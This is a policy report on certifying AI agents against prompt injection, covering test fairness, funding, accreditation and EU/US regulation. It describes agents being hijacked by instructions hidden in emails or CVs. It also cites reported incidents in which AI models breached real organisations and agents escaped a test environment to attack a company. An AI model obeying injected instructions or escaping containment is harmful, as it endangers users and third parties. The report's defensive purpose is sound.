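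In 2017, NSS Labs was preparing to publish negative test results for endpoint protection, software that guards individual computers, made by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike asked a court to prevent publication and lost, according to JD Supra. NSS Labs has since published a plan for testing guardrails.

In September 2018, NSS Labs sued the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with AMTSO, the industry body whose testing rules SecureIQLab says it follows. NSS Labs claimed that the vendors allowed only organisations that complied with AMTSO's standard to test their products, according to MSSP Alert's *NSS Labs Sues CrowdStrike, ESET, Symantec Claiming Security Testing Conspiracy*. It also alleged that the vendors had threatened to stop doing business with testers who voted against the standard, according to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit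 against multiple cybersecurity vendors*.

In May 2019 NSS Labs reached a confidential settlement with CrowdStrike, retracted the 2017 results, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised, TechTarget reports. In August a judge dismissed the antitrust claims, partly because NSS Labs hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market. It also hadn't shown that ESET and AMTSO had taken part. NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October but dropped the case in December, according to Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented Symantec. NSS Labs (2019) said in its own announcement that it had found evidence of a conspiracy before it sued. The judge later refused AMTSO's request for legal fees, according to Law360's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al*.

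The case never reached trial, so no court decided whether the vendors had conspired. An outsider also can't tell from a confidential settlement how serious the faults in the test were. The laboratory may have made a bad mistake, or it may have decided that defending a reasonable test would cost too much. Vendors need a way to correct errors, since a wrong result can reduce their sales, but a buyer who sees only a retraction doesn't learn whether the product was any good.

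A certification scheme can prevent much of this by settling the right to publish before testing starts. Postroom's builder should waive any licence term that restricts testing or publication, and get its suppliers to do the same for Heron and Sieve. A panel that neither side controls should hear disputes and publish its reasons. The certifier should pay to defend tests the panel has upheld, because a small laboratory can't afford years of litigation against a large vendor.

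### A special version for the test

In 2015, the laboratories AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and Virus Bulletin jointly announced that the Chinese antivirus vendor Qihoo 360 had sent them versions of its product running a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender. That engine was off by default in the versions most of its customers used. The laboratories withdrew the certificates and ratings they had given Qihoo 360 that year. Even careful tests of the submitted versions would have measured a product that most customers didn't have.

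AMTSO calls such a version a "Golden Sample". Its rules also cover the subtler case of a product that treats files differently when it recognises names or folder structures that testers use. A guardrail could similarly behave differently when it recognises the simulated bank in AgentDojo, whose contents are public.

Guardrails that run on the vendor's servers make cheating easier. The vendor can change what one account receives without releasing a new version, and it may be able to read every payload the laboratory sends. If it adds those payloads to its filter overnight, the change will look like a routine update. The laboratory can look for sudden improvement during the test, or for better results on its own account than on an ordinary customer's.

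The laboratory should therefore buy a second copy under another name and run the same attacks on both. Suppose Sieve misses 3 of 300 payloads on the copy its vendor supplied and 15 of 300 on the purchased one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The vendor should have to explain the gap, which might have an innocent cause such as different default settings. If a vendor sells only through negotiated contracts, buying anonymously is harder, but the laboratory could ask an existing customer to lend it an account.

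### AMTSO's standard

AMTSO tries to prevent several of these problems with rules about what testers and vendors tell each other. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires a tester to notify every vendor it might include between two months and five business days before the test begins. The test plan must explain the method, the scoring and where the attack samples come from. A vendor can ask the tester to leave its product out, but the tester can refuse unless the test plan lets vendors opt out.

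Vendors can become "Participants" at no extra charge. A Participant must disclose conflicts of interest and any unusual difference between the tested version of its product and the one its customers get. In return, it can check how the tester has configured its product and publish comments on the test plan and results. The tester must disclose its own material conflicts of interest and treat every product equally, whoever commissioned the work. Its disclosure should include any money it receives from a vendor in the test.

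The standard also prohibits vendors from revising a product during a test with the "specific intent" of affecting the results, but allows general improvements. Intent is hard to prove, especially when the revision is an overnight update to a filter.

The rules on disputes are the weakest. Testers don't have to offer a dispute process, and those that do can restrict it, along with previews of the results and access to the evidence, to clients who pay for extra consultancy. Suppose a laboratory wrongly records five failures for each of two guardrails, and only one vendor has paid to dispute them. Correcting only that vendor's score would make the score accurate but the comparison between the two guardrails unfair.

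AMTSO's rules are still in use. Its *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists two vendors that became Participants in one test and six that didn't. Under the 2019 rules, only Participants must disclose a special version, so the other six didn't have to.

#### Does the standard favour vendors?

NSS Labs complained that vendors dominated AMTSO and could easily outvote the testers. American law protects some standard-setting bodies from the strictest antitrust treatment, but only if their procedures balance different interests. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for this protection, and noted that AMTSO admitted to having more vendors than testers as members. The department warned that even a 70% vote doesn't show real consensus if a single group holds most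 of the votes. It didn't conclude that AMTSO had done anything wrong.

The standard's list of contributors supports the complaint about membership. Of the 15 people in the working group for the 2019 version, ten worked for security vendors, two worked for testing laboratories, and none represented a buyers' organisation.

The standard's defenders argue that testers make mistakes and that vendors can help to correct them. AMTSO says in a statement on its standard that the rules make testing fair for vendors and transparent for businesses and consumers. Some testers agreed, including Martijn Grooten, the editor of Virus Bulletin, who welcomed the draft in 2017 because it would help testers adopt clear procedures, according to Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*. NSS Labs' retraction of incomplete results also supports the defenders' case,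 since a vendor with the right to inspect its product's settings early might catch some errors before publication.

The standard's text is less one-sided than its authorship. Testers can include unwilling vendors, and Participants may not interfere with a tester's use of a legally obtained product. But the standard mainly regulates fairness between testers and vendors, and it explicitly disclaims ensuring accurate results. A laboratory could follow every rule while using attacks that any guardrail would stop. A scheme for agents should keep the rules on disclosure, configuration checks and comments, drop paid access to disputes, and give buyers enough votes to block a change.

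### Who should pay

In the table below, a central pool collects fees from builders that apply for a certificate, while a levy also collects from sellers that don't apply.

| Source of money | Incentive for the tester | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor hires the laboratory | Please the client and win repeat business | Vendors can shop for the easiest test |
| Central pool assigns and pays the laboratory | Little reason to please any one builder | The body running the pool still gains from more applicants |
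| Levy on all sellers of agents | Income doesn't depend on who passes or applies | Somebody needs the power to collect it, and sellers may lobby for cheap tests |
| Buyers' subscription | Produce results that help buyers choose | Non-subscribers can benefit without paying, so the laboratory may keep results private |
| Insurer | Predict losses that lead to claims | Uninsured and unnoticed losses matter less, and the insurer may keep its data |
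| State | No need for sales or repeat customers | Budgets, political priorities and national interests may decide what gets tested |

The evidence is strongest for a central pool, though in Gujarat the researchers raised the money themselves and the regulator could order plants to take part. Strobl and Xia's comparison gives some support to payment by buyers. But a subscriber can easily pass on a one-line result such as "Sieve failed", which makes it hard to charge anyone else for it.

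A new scheme would probably do best to fund the main test from a pool of builders' fees and surprise retests with buyers' money. Builders have a reason to pay for the main test because they want the certificate. Large customers have a reason to pay for retests because they suffer if a certified agent gets worse, whereas the builder would often prefer not to know. A state grant could cover the first few years, before the certificate is valuable enough to attract applicants. Small firms would struggle to afford a flat fee, so the pool could charge according to revenue, as long as the fee never depended on the result.

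### An independent test of Postroom

Postroom's builder would pay the pool before learning which laboratory would test the product. The certifier would exclude any laboratory that had recently advised the builder or its suppliers and draw one of the rest at random. The laboratory would buy Postroom through an ordinary account, then compare the purchased version with the one in the application. The builder could check the settings but would not see the secret payloads or learn when the adaptive attacks would begin.

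The certifier would send a random fifth of completed tests to a second laboratory. If a recheck costs as much as a test, this adds about 20% to the average cost. The second laboratory should not know the original score, and it should receive a few products with planted weaknesses and a few that have already done well, so it can't guess which result the certifier expects.

The certifier should list failures in the same public register as passes. Builders will object that publishing a failure helps attackers, and publishing the working payload would. The certifier could give the builder 60 days to fix the product, then publish the date, version and results without the payload. It should publish on schedule even if the builder withdraws, because otherwise builders could retake the test in private until they passed by luck.

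Vendors can respond well to bad publicity, as some firewall makers did in 2025. That November, NSS Labs, which had closed in 2020 and since relaunched, tested seven firewalls for the non-profit CyberRatings.org. Their security scores ranged from 46.37% to 99.59%, and Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks received "Caution" ratings. Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks repaired their products and asked for retests, which raised both ratings to "Recommended" 20 days after the first results came out. The testing was not fully independent, since press coverage and announcements that month named the same man as chief executive of both organisations, and NSS Labs also sells testing services to vendors. Still, buyers could see both the original failures and the repairs.

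For those retests, the vendors submitted new versions to fix known faults. For Postroom, the laboratory should buy the repaired version itself and include new attacks of the same kind, because the builder may have blocked only the payloads it saw. The attackers shouldn't know whether they have the old version or the repaired one. The laboratory should also retest without warning a few months later. NSS Labs has found that firewall vendors repair this sort of weakness and then reintroduce it when later engineering teams neglect the work or add complex features.

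## Setting up and accrediting a certification body

Someone has to hold the money that pays Postroom's testers, choose the laboratory at random, judge its report and keep the public register. AIUC combines some of these jobs with selling insurance. A more independent body could copy much of its structure from two older security schemes, though these also show how long queues can get.

### The order of work

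The founders first choose a legal form, because the body must be able to sign enforceable contracts and pay damages for its mistakes. A government office doesn't need customers, but private founders can't create one. An ordinary company can start quickly, but its shareholders gain from every extra certificate. A non-profit company avoids both problems, provided its constitution stops vendors from holding most of the votes.

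The next step is to divide the work among separate organisations. A committee of buyers, builders and independent researchers writes the requirements, such as the forbidden outcomes, attack budgets and pass marks. Laboratories attack the products and report the results. A certification office checks the reports and grants or refuses certificates. If one body did all of this, it could lower a pass mark to let through a client that had just failed. Buyers need real influence on the committee because, as the textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* explains, one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure.

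The office and the laboratories then apply for accreditation from a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain. Assessors normally want to watch real work, so accreditation may not come until the pilot is under way. During the pilot, two laboratories should test the same three products, and the office should issue no certificates, since the results may show that the pass marks are too low or that the laboratories can't agree.

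The office publishes the requirements and the pilot results, including any disagreements, and starts taking applications. It should admit more laboratories only once it can tell a good one from a bad one. Admitting them earlier would shorten the wait, but weak laboratories would give some builders certificates they didn't deserve.

### What the two ISO standards require

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing laboratories. It requires a laboratory to be impartial, employ competent staff, validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results and keep records that would let someone repeat the test. Where possible, the laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories.

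ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for organisations that certify products. The certifier can't design or sell the products it certifies, or advise clients on them. Someone who took no part in the evaluation must decide whether to certify the product. The certifier also needs a procedure for complaints and appeals, a list of certified products, and a way to consult interested parties without letting one group dominate.

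An accreditor would catch many of the faults already described, such as missing records or a laboratory testing defences it advised on. But neither standard specifies how strong the test attacks must be, so a laboratory could validate a weak attack program, document it fully and get the same poor results every time. ISO/IEC 17065 also leaves the product requirements to whoever writes the scheme, so an accredited certifier can apply weak ones.

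Accreditation normally covers named test methods, which is a problem when attackers invent new techniques every month. Some accreditors offer a "flexible scope", under which a laboratory can update its methods within agreed limits. For agents, the limits could fix the rules for attack budgets, records and judging success, but let the laboratory change the attacks.

### Comparison rounds between laboratories

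In most fields, an organiser checks laboratories by sending them all the same sample. Two laboratories that measure the lead in one bottle of water should get nearly the same figure, and a large gap means at least one has made a mistake. Comparing results is a less reliable check for prompt injection testing, because two skilled teams can both do good work attacking the same agent and still get very different results.

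Suppose five laboratories each attack an identical copy of Postroom in 60 scenarios and break 8, 10, 12, 14 and 21 of them. The average is 13 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 5. If the certificate allows 12 broken scenarios, Postroom passes at three laboratories and fails at two. Organisers of ordinary rounds often question results more than two or three standard deviations from the average, but all five of these are closer than that. The rule also treats high and low results alike, so in a larger group it could flag the best attackers as faulty.

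A round comparing laboratories that test agents should therefore use the same two checks as a recheck of a single test. In the first, every laboratory reruns the same recorded attacks and judges the same 200 transcripts, and the results should agree closely. In the second, each laboratory attacks a product with, say, ten planted weaknesses, and the organiser counts how many the laboratory finds.

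If the pass mark is seven out of ten, a laboratory with an 80% chance of finding each weakness passes 88% of the time, while one with a 50% chance passes 17% of the time. Requiring a pass in two rounds reduces the weaker laboratory's chance of passing to 3%, but it also reduces the better one's to 77%. The organiser could let a laboratory that fails one of the two rounds take a third round. These figures assume that a laboratory's chance of finding one weakness doesn't depend on whether it finds the others.

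The overlap between two teams' findings can also be used to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. If one team breaks 12 scenarios and another breaks 15, with six in common, the second team found half of what the first found. If it also found half of all the breakable scenarios, there are about 30. The teams found 21 between them, so both missed about nine. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The estimate is probably too low here, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses.

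When two laboratories disagree about a real product, the office shouldn't average their results, because one attack that works reliably proves that a weakness exists, even if others failed to find it. But a product attacked by two teams will also look worse than a rival attacked by only one. The office could publish the first laboratory's score to compare products, and require the builder to fix every break that either laboratory can reproduce.

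### Two working models

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as network equipment, operating systems and smart cards. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the FIPS 140 validation programme jointly with Canada's cyber security centre.

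| | Common Criteria | FIPS 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | The standard supplies a catalogue; expert groups or the vendor choose from it | NIST |
| Who tests | Laboratories that a national scheme has licensed | Laboratories that a NIST programme has accredited |
| Who decides | The national scheme | NIST and the Canadian centre |
| Where the result counts | Member countries, within limits | Mainly the US and Canadian governments |

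#### Common Criteria

Under Common Criteria, the vendor writes a "security target", a list of the properties it claims for the product. In some countries it also chooses and pays the laboratory. The laboratory checks the claims and sends a report to the national scheme, which decides whether to certify the product. Statistics in the *Certified Products List*, which run to 2025, show 1,786 current entries and 4,417 archived ones, with some products in more than one category.

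The system's main attraction is that a vendor can certify a product once and sell it in many countries. Membership is still growing. Bangladesh and Cyprus joined in 2025 as countries that accept certificates but don't issue them, according to *IT Security Evaluation and Certification* by IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme.

However, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, recognition covers only evaluations against shared requirements that an international technical group has developed, and other evaluations at the two lowest of the standard's seven assurance levels. Governments are thus more willing to trust foreign laboratories with standardised checks than with deeper evaluations. Agent certifiers could likewise recognise each other's results on the fixed public attacks first, and add the adaptive results after enough comparison rounds.

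Laboratories set their own fees, so there is no standard price. Cost is perhaps the most widely cited objection to certification, according to Corsec's *Deconstructing Common Criteria*, though Corsec, a consultancy, argues that the expense is manageable. An evaluation at a high assurance level can take one or two years, and the vendor has often released a new version by then. Critics also doubt that laboratories in different countries are equally strict. Certificates also differ in how long they last. On 1 June 2026, the US scheme certified a Juniper network switch for two years and the French scheme certified a smart-card application for five, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public database.

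#### FIPS 140

NIST's *Modules In Process* describes how a module gets its certificate. An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends NIST its report with a recommendation. Once the fee is paid, NIST staff quickly check the report for obvious gaps, and it then waits for reviewers. The reviewers send comments, the laboratory answers them or tests again, and both sides make a final check before NIST issues the certificate.

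In 2026, NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 for a full submission, depending on the security level. The fee for the lowest level was $8,000 in 2019. NIST charges up to $4,000 more for a complicated or badly written report, and $5,500 or less for changes to a module that already has a certificate. The laboratory charges its own fee. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process, including consultants, can easily cost over $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

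The worst problem has been long waits for validation. NIST began accepting modules under the current version, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, but only 19 had completed validation by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then announced that it would allow provisional validation of modules that had been waiting since before that January. This didn't shorten the queue much, according to slides by Lawlor (2025), from the testing laboratory Lightship Security. In September 2025, 236 modules were in process and roughly 15 people were working on the whole programme, which had issued seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

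An Intel module was on the FIPS 140 Modules in Process list for at least 341 days between June 2025 and May 2026, and for 250 of those days it was waiting for a review to start, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

The queue has since shrunk considerably. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules in Process List* showed 181 modules, of which only 13 were waiting for a reviewer. Nine of these had waited less than five weeks. The other four, all from the SK hynix group, had waited 11 to 16 months, and the list does not include the reason. ABI Research's figure of almost two years before review begins therefore looks out of date, and its estimate of the total time may also be too long.

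The process is still slow, even with a shorter queue. About 70 modules were under review on that date, one of them since July. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate before the end of the year, according to *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026). By 18 November the module had only reached the stage where NIST considers the laboratory's answers to NIST's comments.

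NIST accepts much of the criticism. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that parts of the process are manual and that it often takes too long for the industry. They describe a prototype that shows the laboratory which evidence is missing, assembles one of the required documents and issues a certificate once everything is complete. The laboratory atsec, which is helping to build the automation, argues in *Embracing ACMVP at a Crossroads* that staff cuts at NIST have made it more urgent.

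An office that certifies agents could also use software to check that a laboratory made all the required attack attempts, tested the right version and counted the successes correctly. A person would still have to judge how skilled the attackers were. The office should hire enough reviewers to keep some of their time free, because many agents would go through several versions during a 250-day wait.

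### Keeping the attack library secret

The secret attack set loses its value if a builder trains on it. The certification office should hold the master copy, require two people to approve each release and log everyone who opens it. A laboratory should get only the payloads for its current test. The office can also give each laboratory slightly different wording so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. The office must first check that the variants work equally well, or some products will face an easier test.

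Products that run on a vendor's servers are harder to deal with, because the laboratory has to send payloads to those servers. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep or study the payloads, but the office can't easily verify that the vendor has complied. The office should treat a payload as partly exposed once a laboratory has used it on such a product, and keep a reserve of unused payloads for surprise retests.

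Comparing old and new payloads can reveal a leak. Suppose Sieve misses 2% of the old payloads, which its vendor could have seen, and 9% of the new ones. The new payloads may be harder to detect, so the laboratory should also run both groups on a copy of Sieve saved before the first test. If that copy misses both groups equally often, the vendor has probably trained on the old payloads.

To keep a set of 200 payloads and replace a third of them each quarter, the office needs about 400 in its first year. Competitions can supply some of them.

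### Access and permission

A laboratory can see from outside that Postroom sent a file to a stranger, but not whether Sieve flagged the email first. The laboratory needs logs of each tool call, each guardrail decision and the exact model version. A builder could supply incomplete logs, so the laboratory should check them against its own mail server's records.

The laboratory also needs to know that nothing has changed during the test. Heron's developer might update the model without telling anyone. The laboratory could run the same 20 payloads every morning and pause the test if the results shift. This check will miss small changes, so the laboratory should also receive any notice of changes that the developer gives the builder.

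The builder's permission to attack Postroom doesn't cover Heron's servers or those of the company that hosts the mail. Without written consent from both companies, the laboratory may break their terms of use or the law on unauthorised access. Their security staff might also suspend the laboratory's accounts during the test. The consent should name the accounts, dates and kinds of attack, and give a telephone number that either side can use to stop the test. If a supplier refuses, the laboratory should attack a separate installation or leave that supplier's part of the system out of the certificate.

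### Keeping test agents away from real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Those evaluations tested how well the models could attack, whereas a certification laboratory tests whether strangers can hijack an agent. But a hijacked agent also has working tools and harmful instructions, and it could reach somebody else's computer through a gap in the test network.

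A laboratory should therefore run Postroom on a network with no route to the internet except a relay to Heron. An imitation mail server accepts messages to any address but delivers none. All the passwords and files are fake, so a leak does little damage. Before each test, staff should try to reach an outside computer they control from inside the network, using every method available to the agent, including image URLs. During the test, a separate program should stop the run if it detects an attempt to send unapproved traffic out of the network.

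The laboratory can't seal off a product that runs only on the vendor's servers. It can use accounts whose contacts, files and websites all belong to the laboratory, and ask the vendor to block messages to anyone else. The block may itself stop attacks, so if an attack makes the agent try to send a file, the laboratory should count the attack as successful even if the block prevents delivery.

### Telling vendors about new weaknesses

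Testers will find attacks that work on products people are already using. SecureIQLab plans to tell the affected vendor privately and allow time for a fix before disclosing anything publicly. A certification office needs to tell more people than the vendor, because a weakness found in Postroom may come from Heron, which other builders also use. CAISI reports that some families of attack worked across several models and scenarios.

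The office should send the working payload to the companies that can fix the fault and a general warning to other certified builders. The 60-day limit for publishing Postroom's failures could apply here too, or a shorter one could if criminals are already using the attack. The office loses a good secret payload with each disclosure, but it should accept that loss because withholding the attack to protect a test would leave real users exposed.

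### Finding enough skilled attackers

People who can beat a well-defended agent can also work for AI developers and guardrail vendors, or enter competitions for prizes. A laboratory that charges a fixed fee per test will struggle to match the best salaries. It can instead hire specialists for short rounds of testing, pay them extra for new kinds of attack and let them publish their work after the vendors have fixed the flaws. Part-time specialists may also work for the vendors they test, so the laboratory has to check for conflicts of interest before each round.

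Training new attackers on old versions of certified products would help in the longer term. The weaknesses planted for past comparison rounds would make good exercises because the trainer already knows what they are.

### A first-year budget for 15 products

The following plan covers a certification office and two laboratories, with three months of preparation and nine of testing. Every quantity and price is an assumption made for this report unless the text names a source.

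Both laboratories test the three pilot products. Each of the other 12 goes to one laboratory, and the office sends three of them to the second for a recheck. If each of these 21 tests takes 12 weeks of one tester's time, the total is 252 weeks. In nine months, a tester has about 28 weeks for this work after leave, training and developing new attacks. Nine testers would have just enough time, so the plan has ten, plus a head for each laboratory.

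The office employs a director, two reviewers, a quality manager and a custodian for the attack library. If each report takes two weeks to review, the 21 reports take up three-quarters of the reviewers' available time. The office leaves the remaining quarter free so that reports don't queue for review.

With the attack quantities suggested for Postroom, each test needs up to 17,000 agent runs to cover the automated attacks with the guardrail on and off. Ordinary tasks add 800 runs and the human attackers perhaps 4,000, for a total of up to about 22,000.

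| Item | Author's assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 12 people at $220,000 each, including overheads | $2,640,000 |
| Certification office staff | 5 people at $180,000 each, including overheads | $900,000 |
| Requirements committee | Members' fees, travel and a part-time secretary | $120,000 |
| Human attackers | 21 rounds, each with 20 specialists working 20 hours over two weeks at $100 an hour, plus $5,000 in rewards | $945,000 |
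| Computing | 21 tests of 22,000 runs at $0.50 a run | $231,000 |
| Isolated networks | Two at $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Secret attack library | 400 payloads at $250 | $100,000 |
| Accreditation | Three organisations at $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Comparison round | A contractor to plant weaknesses and score the results | $60,000 |
| Product copies | 15 at $4,000 | $60,000 |
| Legal advice and insurance | One year for all three organisations | $250,000 |
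| Contingency | 10% of the items above | $570,600 |
| **Total** | | **$6,276,600** |

This comes to about $418,000 per product, roughly double ABI Research's minimum for a FIPS 140-3 validation. Startup costs account for part of the difference. In a second year without the preparation months, the same ten testers could handle about 25 products and recheck five of them. Staff costs per product would then fall from $236,000 to about $142,000.

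Few of the prices have a good public comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration charges a food certifier $53,440 to apply to it directly for accreditation, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Announces FY 2026 User Fees* (2025). An accreditor with no experience of AI agents might charge more for the extra work.

The 12 weeks per test is the assumption that matters most, and the pilot should measure it. SecureIQLab's plan allowed five weeks to test up to 18 guardrails, but it doesn't specify how many people would do the work or require adaptive attacks. If testing a whole agent took 18 weeks of a tester's time instead of 12, the laboratories would need five more testers to keep the same slack, at a cost of about $1.2 million. The office should wait for the pilot's timesheets before it fixes the fee or promises builders a date.

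## Laws, purchasing rules and insurance that could require certification

To get Postroom certified, its builder would have to pay for a test that Postroom might fail and let the certifier publish the failure. Few companies will volunteer for that without a strong reason. A government could require certification by law, large customers could refuse to buy uncertified agents, or insurers could charge more to cover them. As of December 2026, no law, purchasing rule or insurer appears to force an agent's builder to pass an independent prompt injection test, although a draft European standard already defines the attack.

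### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". A stranger who uses an email to make an agent send out files is doing this. But the full wording, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, doesn't mention prompt injection. It lists poisoned training data, tampered models, attacks on confidentiality, model flaws and inputs designed to make a model err, and it sets no attack budget or pass mark. Nolte, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also finds shortcomings in the provision and a gap between its legal terms and machine-learning research.

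The duty covers only high-risk systems, which are mainly those for sensitive uses, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and safety components of products such as medical devices. Postroom probably isn't high-risk when an office uses it for ordinary mail, but a version that ranked job applicants probably would be. An applicant could attack that version by hiding an instruction in a CV.

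An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. It delayed the Act's high-risk duties, including Article 15, until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the Act's rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. They include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Some sellers of AI security nevertheless claim that the Act has required independent evaluation since August 2026.

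The sellers' claim will be wrong for most systems even after December 2027. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers themselves assess nearly all systems for sensitive uses. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, mainly assess some biometric systems and products whose own safety laws require it. The builder of the recruitment version of Postroom could therefore check its own defences and sign its own declaration.

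According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules will cover systems already in service before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. A builder could avoid the duties by releasing its agent early, though regular model changes might soon make them apply.

### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is too general for a laboratory to test against, so testing depends largely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, its product gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators treat it as meeting the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

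CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft standard on AI cybersecurity, is the closest thing to an official test for prompt injection. It defines indirect prompt injection as an attack that embeds instructions in data an AI system later processes, such as documents or web content. The draft describes an adversarial example, one of the attacks in Article 15, as an input slightly changed from a normal one, such as an image with added noise. The separate definition of indirect prompt injection is useful because that description doesn't cover an email asking for three files.

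The draft briefly covers adversarial testing, the attacker's knowledge, red-teaming, acceptance criteria and the events that trigger a new test. According to the contents list in the German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the testing chapter takes up about four pages, and the acceptance criteria share a page with the start of the next chapter. The standard is therefore unlikely to set attack budgets for different kinds of agent. It is more likely to let providers choose their own criteria and justify them. The introduction already lets a provider replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable if it documents why.

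The draft went out for comment in May 2026, and its catalogue entry lists publication for January 2027, but that date may slip. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard to gain legal effect did so on 14 October 2026, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). It covers how a provider manages quality, and using it is voluntary.

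Outsiders also find it hard to follow how these standards develop. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes a request of 27 November for more openness. If outsiders can't see who proposed weakening a test, these standards could draw complaints like those about vendors' influence on AMTSO.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

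A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may cover more agents because it applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, even when their use is not high-risk. Its main requirements apply from December 2027. A purely online service can fall outside the law, so whether it covers Postroom may depend on whether customers install an app or only use a website.

Most manufacturers will be able to assess their own products under this law too, but firewalls need an outside assessor. Although Sieve's vendor calls its product an "AI firewall", a filter for emails probably doesn't belong in that category, because legislators had network traffic in mind.

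Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. EchoLeak has an entry in the public register of software flaws, so a similar attack on a product covered by the Act would probably count as exploiting a vulnerability. Over time, these reports could reveal careful attacks that searches of public web pages miss, but only if the manufacturer notices them.

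Standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are also arriving slowly. The first was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Another 17 opened for comment in August. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) lists password managers, antivirus software, smart home assistants, toys and wearables as examples of the products covered. The examples don't include office email agents, but a home assistant that reads messages aloud and controls the door locks is vulnerable to prompt injection in much the same way.

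### American bills and the White House accord

Congress has gone further than the EU in proposing certificates for agents, but its proposals are still bills. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), covers agents that act for a user on platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Under the draft, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could recognise independent certifiers. These certifiers would publish standards for agents and reassess them periodically. Courts and the FTC would presume that a certified agent met its legal duties unless someone showed otherwise.

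The duties include reasonably protecting user data and acting as the user directs, and a hijacked agent could easily breach both. But the draft's list of duties doesn't name prompt injection, so the certifiers would have to decide whether to test for it and how thoroughly.

The draft would also bar the FTC from recognising a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. This would stop a vendor from running its own certifier, but a certifier could still get 49% of its revenue from one vendor. It could also get all its revenue from ten vendors that each chose and paid the certifier themselves, as Gujarat's plants once chose and paid their auditors.

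Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would give NIST a year to write standards for using agents securely. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would cover evaluating agents' security and keeping tamper-proof logs of their actions.

The bill's name points to a problem with this wave of lawmaking, which is that it may not address prompt injection. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, Dempsey connects the recent rush of regulation to this and similar incidents, which by one account number in the tens of thousands. In these incidents, agents misbehave without a stranger's instructions. Lawmakers who respond to them may require inventories, logs and better containment, which are useful,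 without requiring anyone to check whether an attacker can take control of an agent through an email. In October 2026, US agencies published ten voluntary practices that similarly deal with agents that take significant uninstructed actions during training and evaluation.

State measures mostly concern who does the checking. In the versions legislators considered in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state designate private certifiers, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither bill would require Postroom's builder to seek certification. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which might cover the company behind Heron but not a small firm that builds on it. An auditor can also confirm that a developer follows its own safety procedures without testing the model against hostile emails.

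On 29 September 2026, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court. Its reported terms cover how companies govern themselves and include no test for agent hijacking.

### Britain, Italy and Singapore

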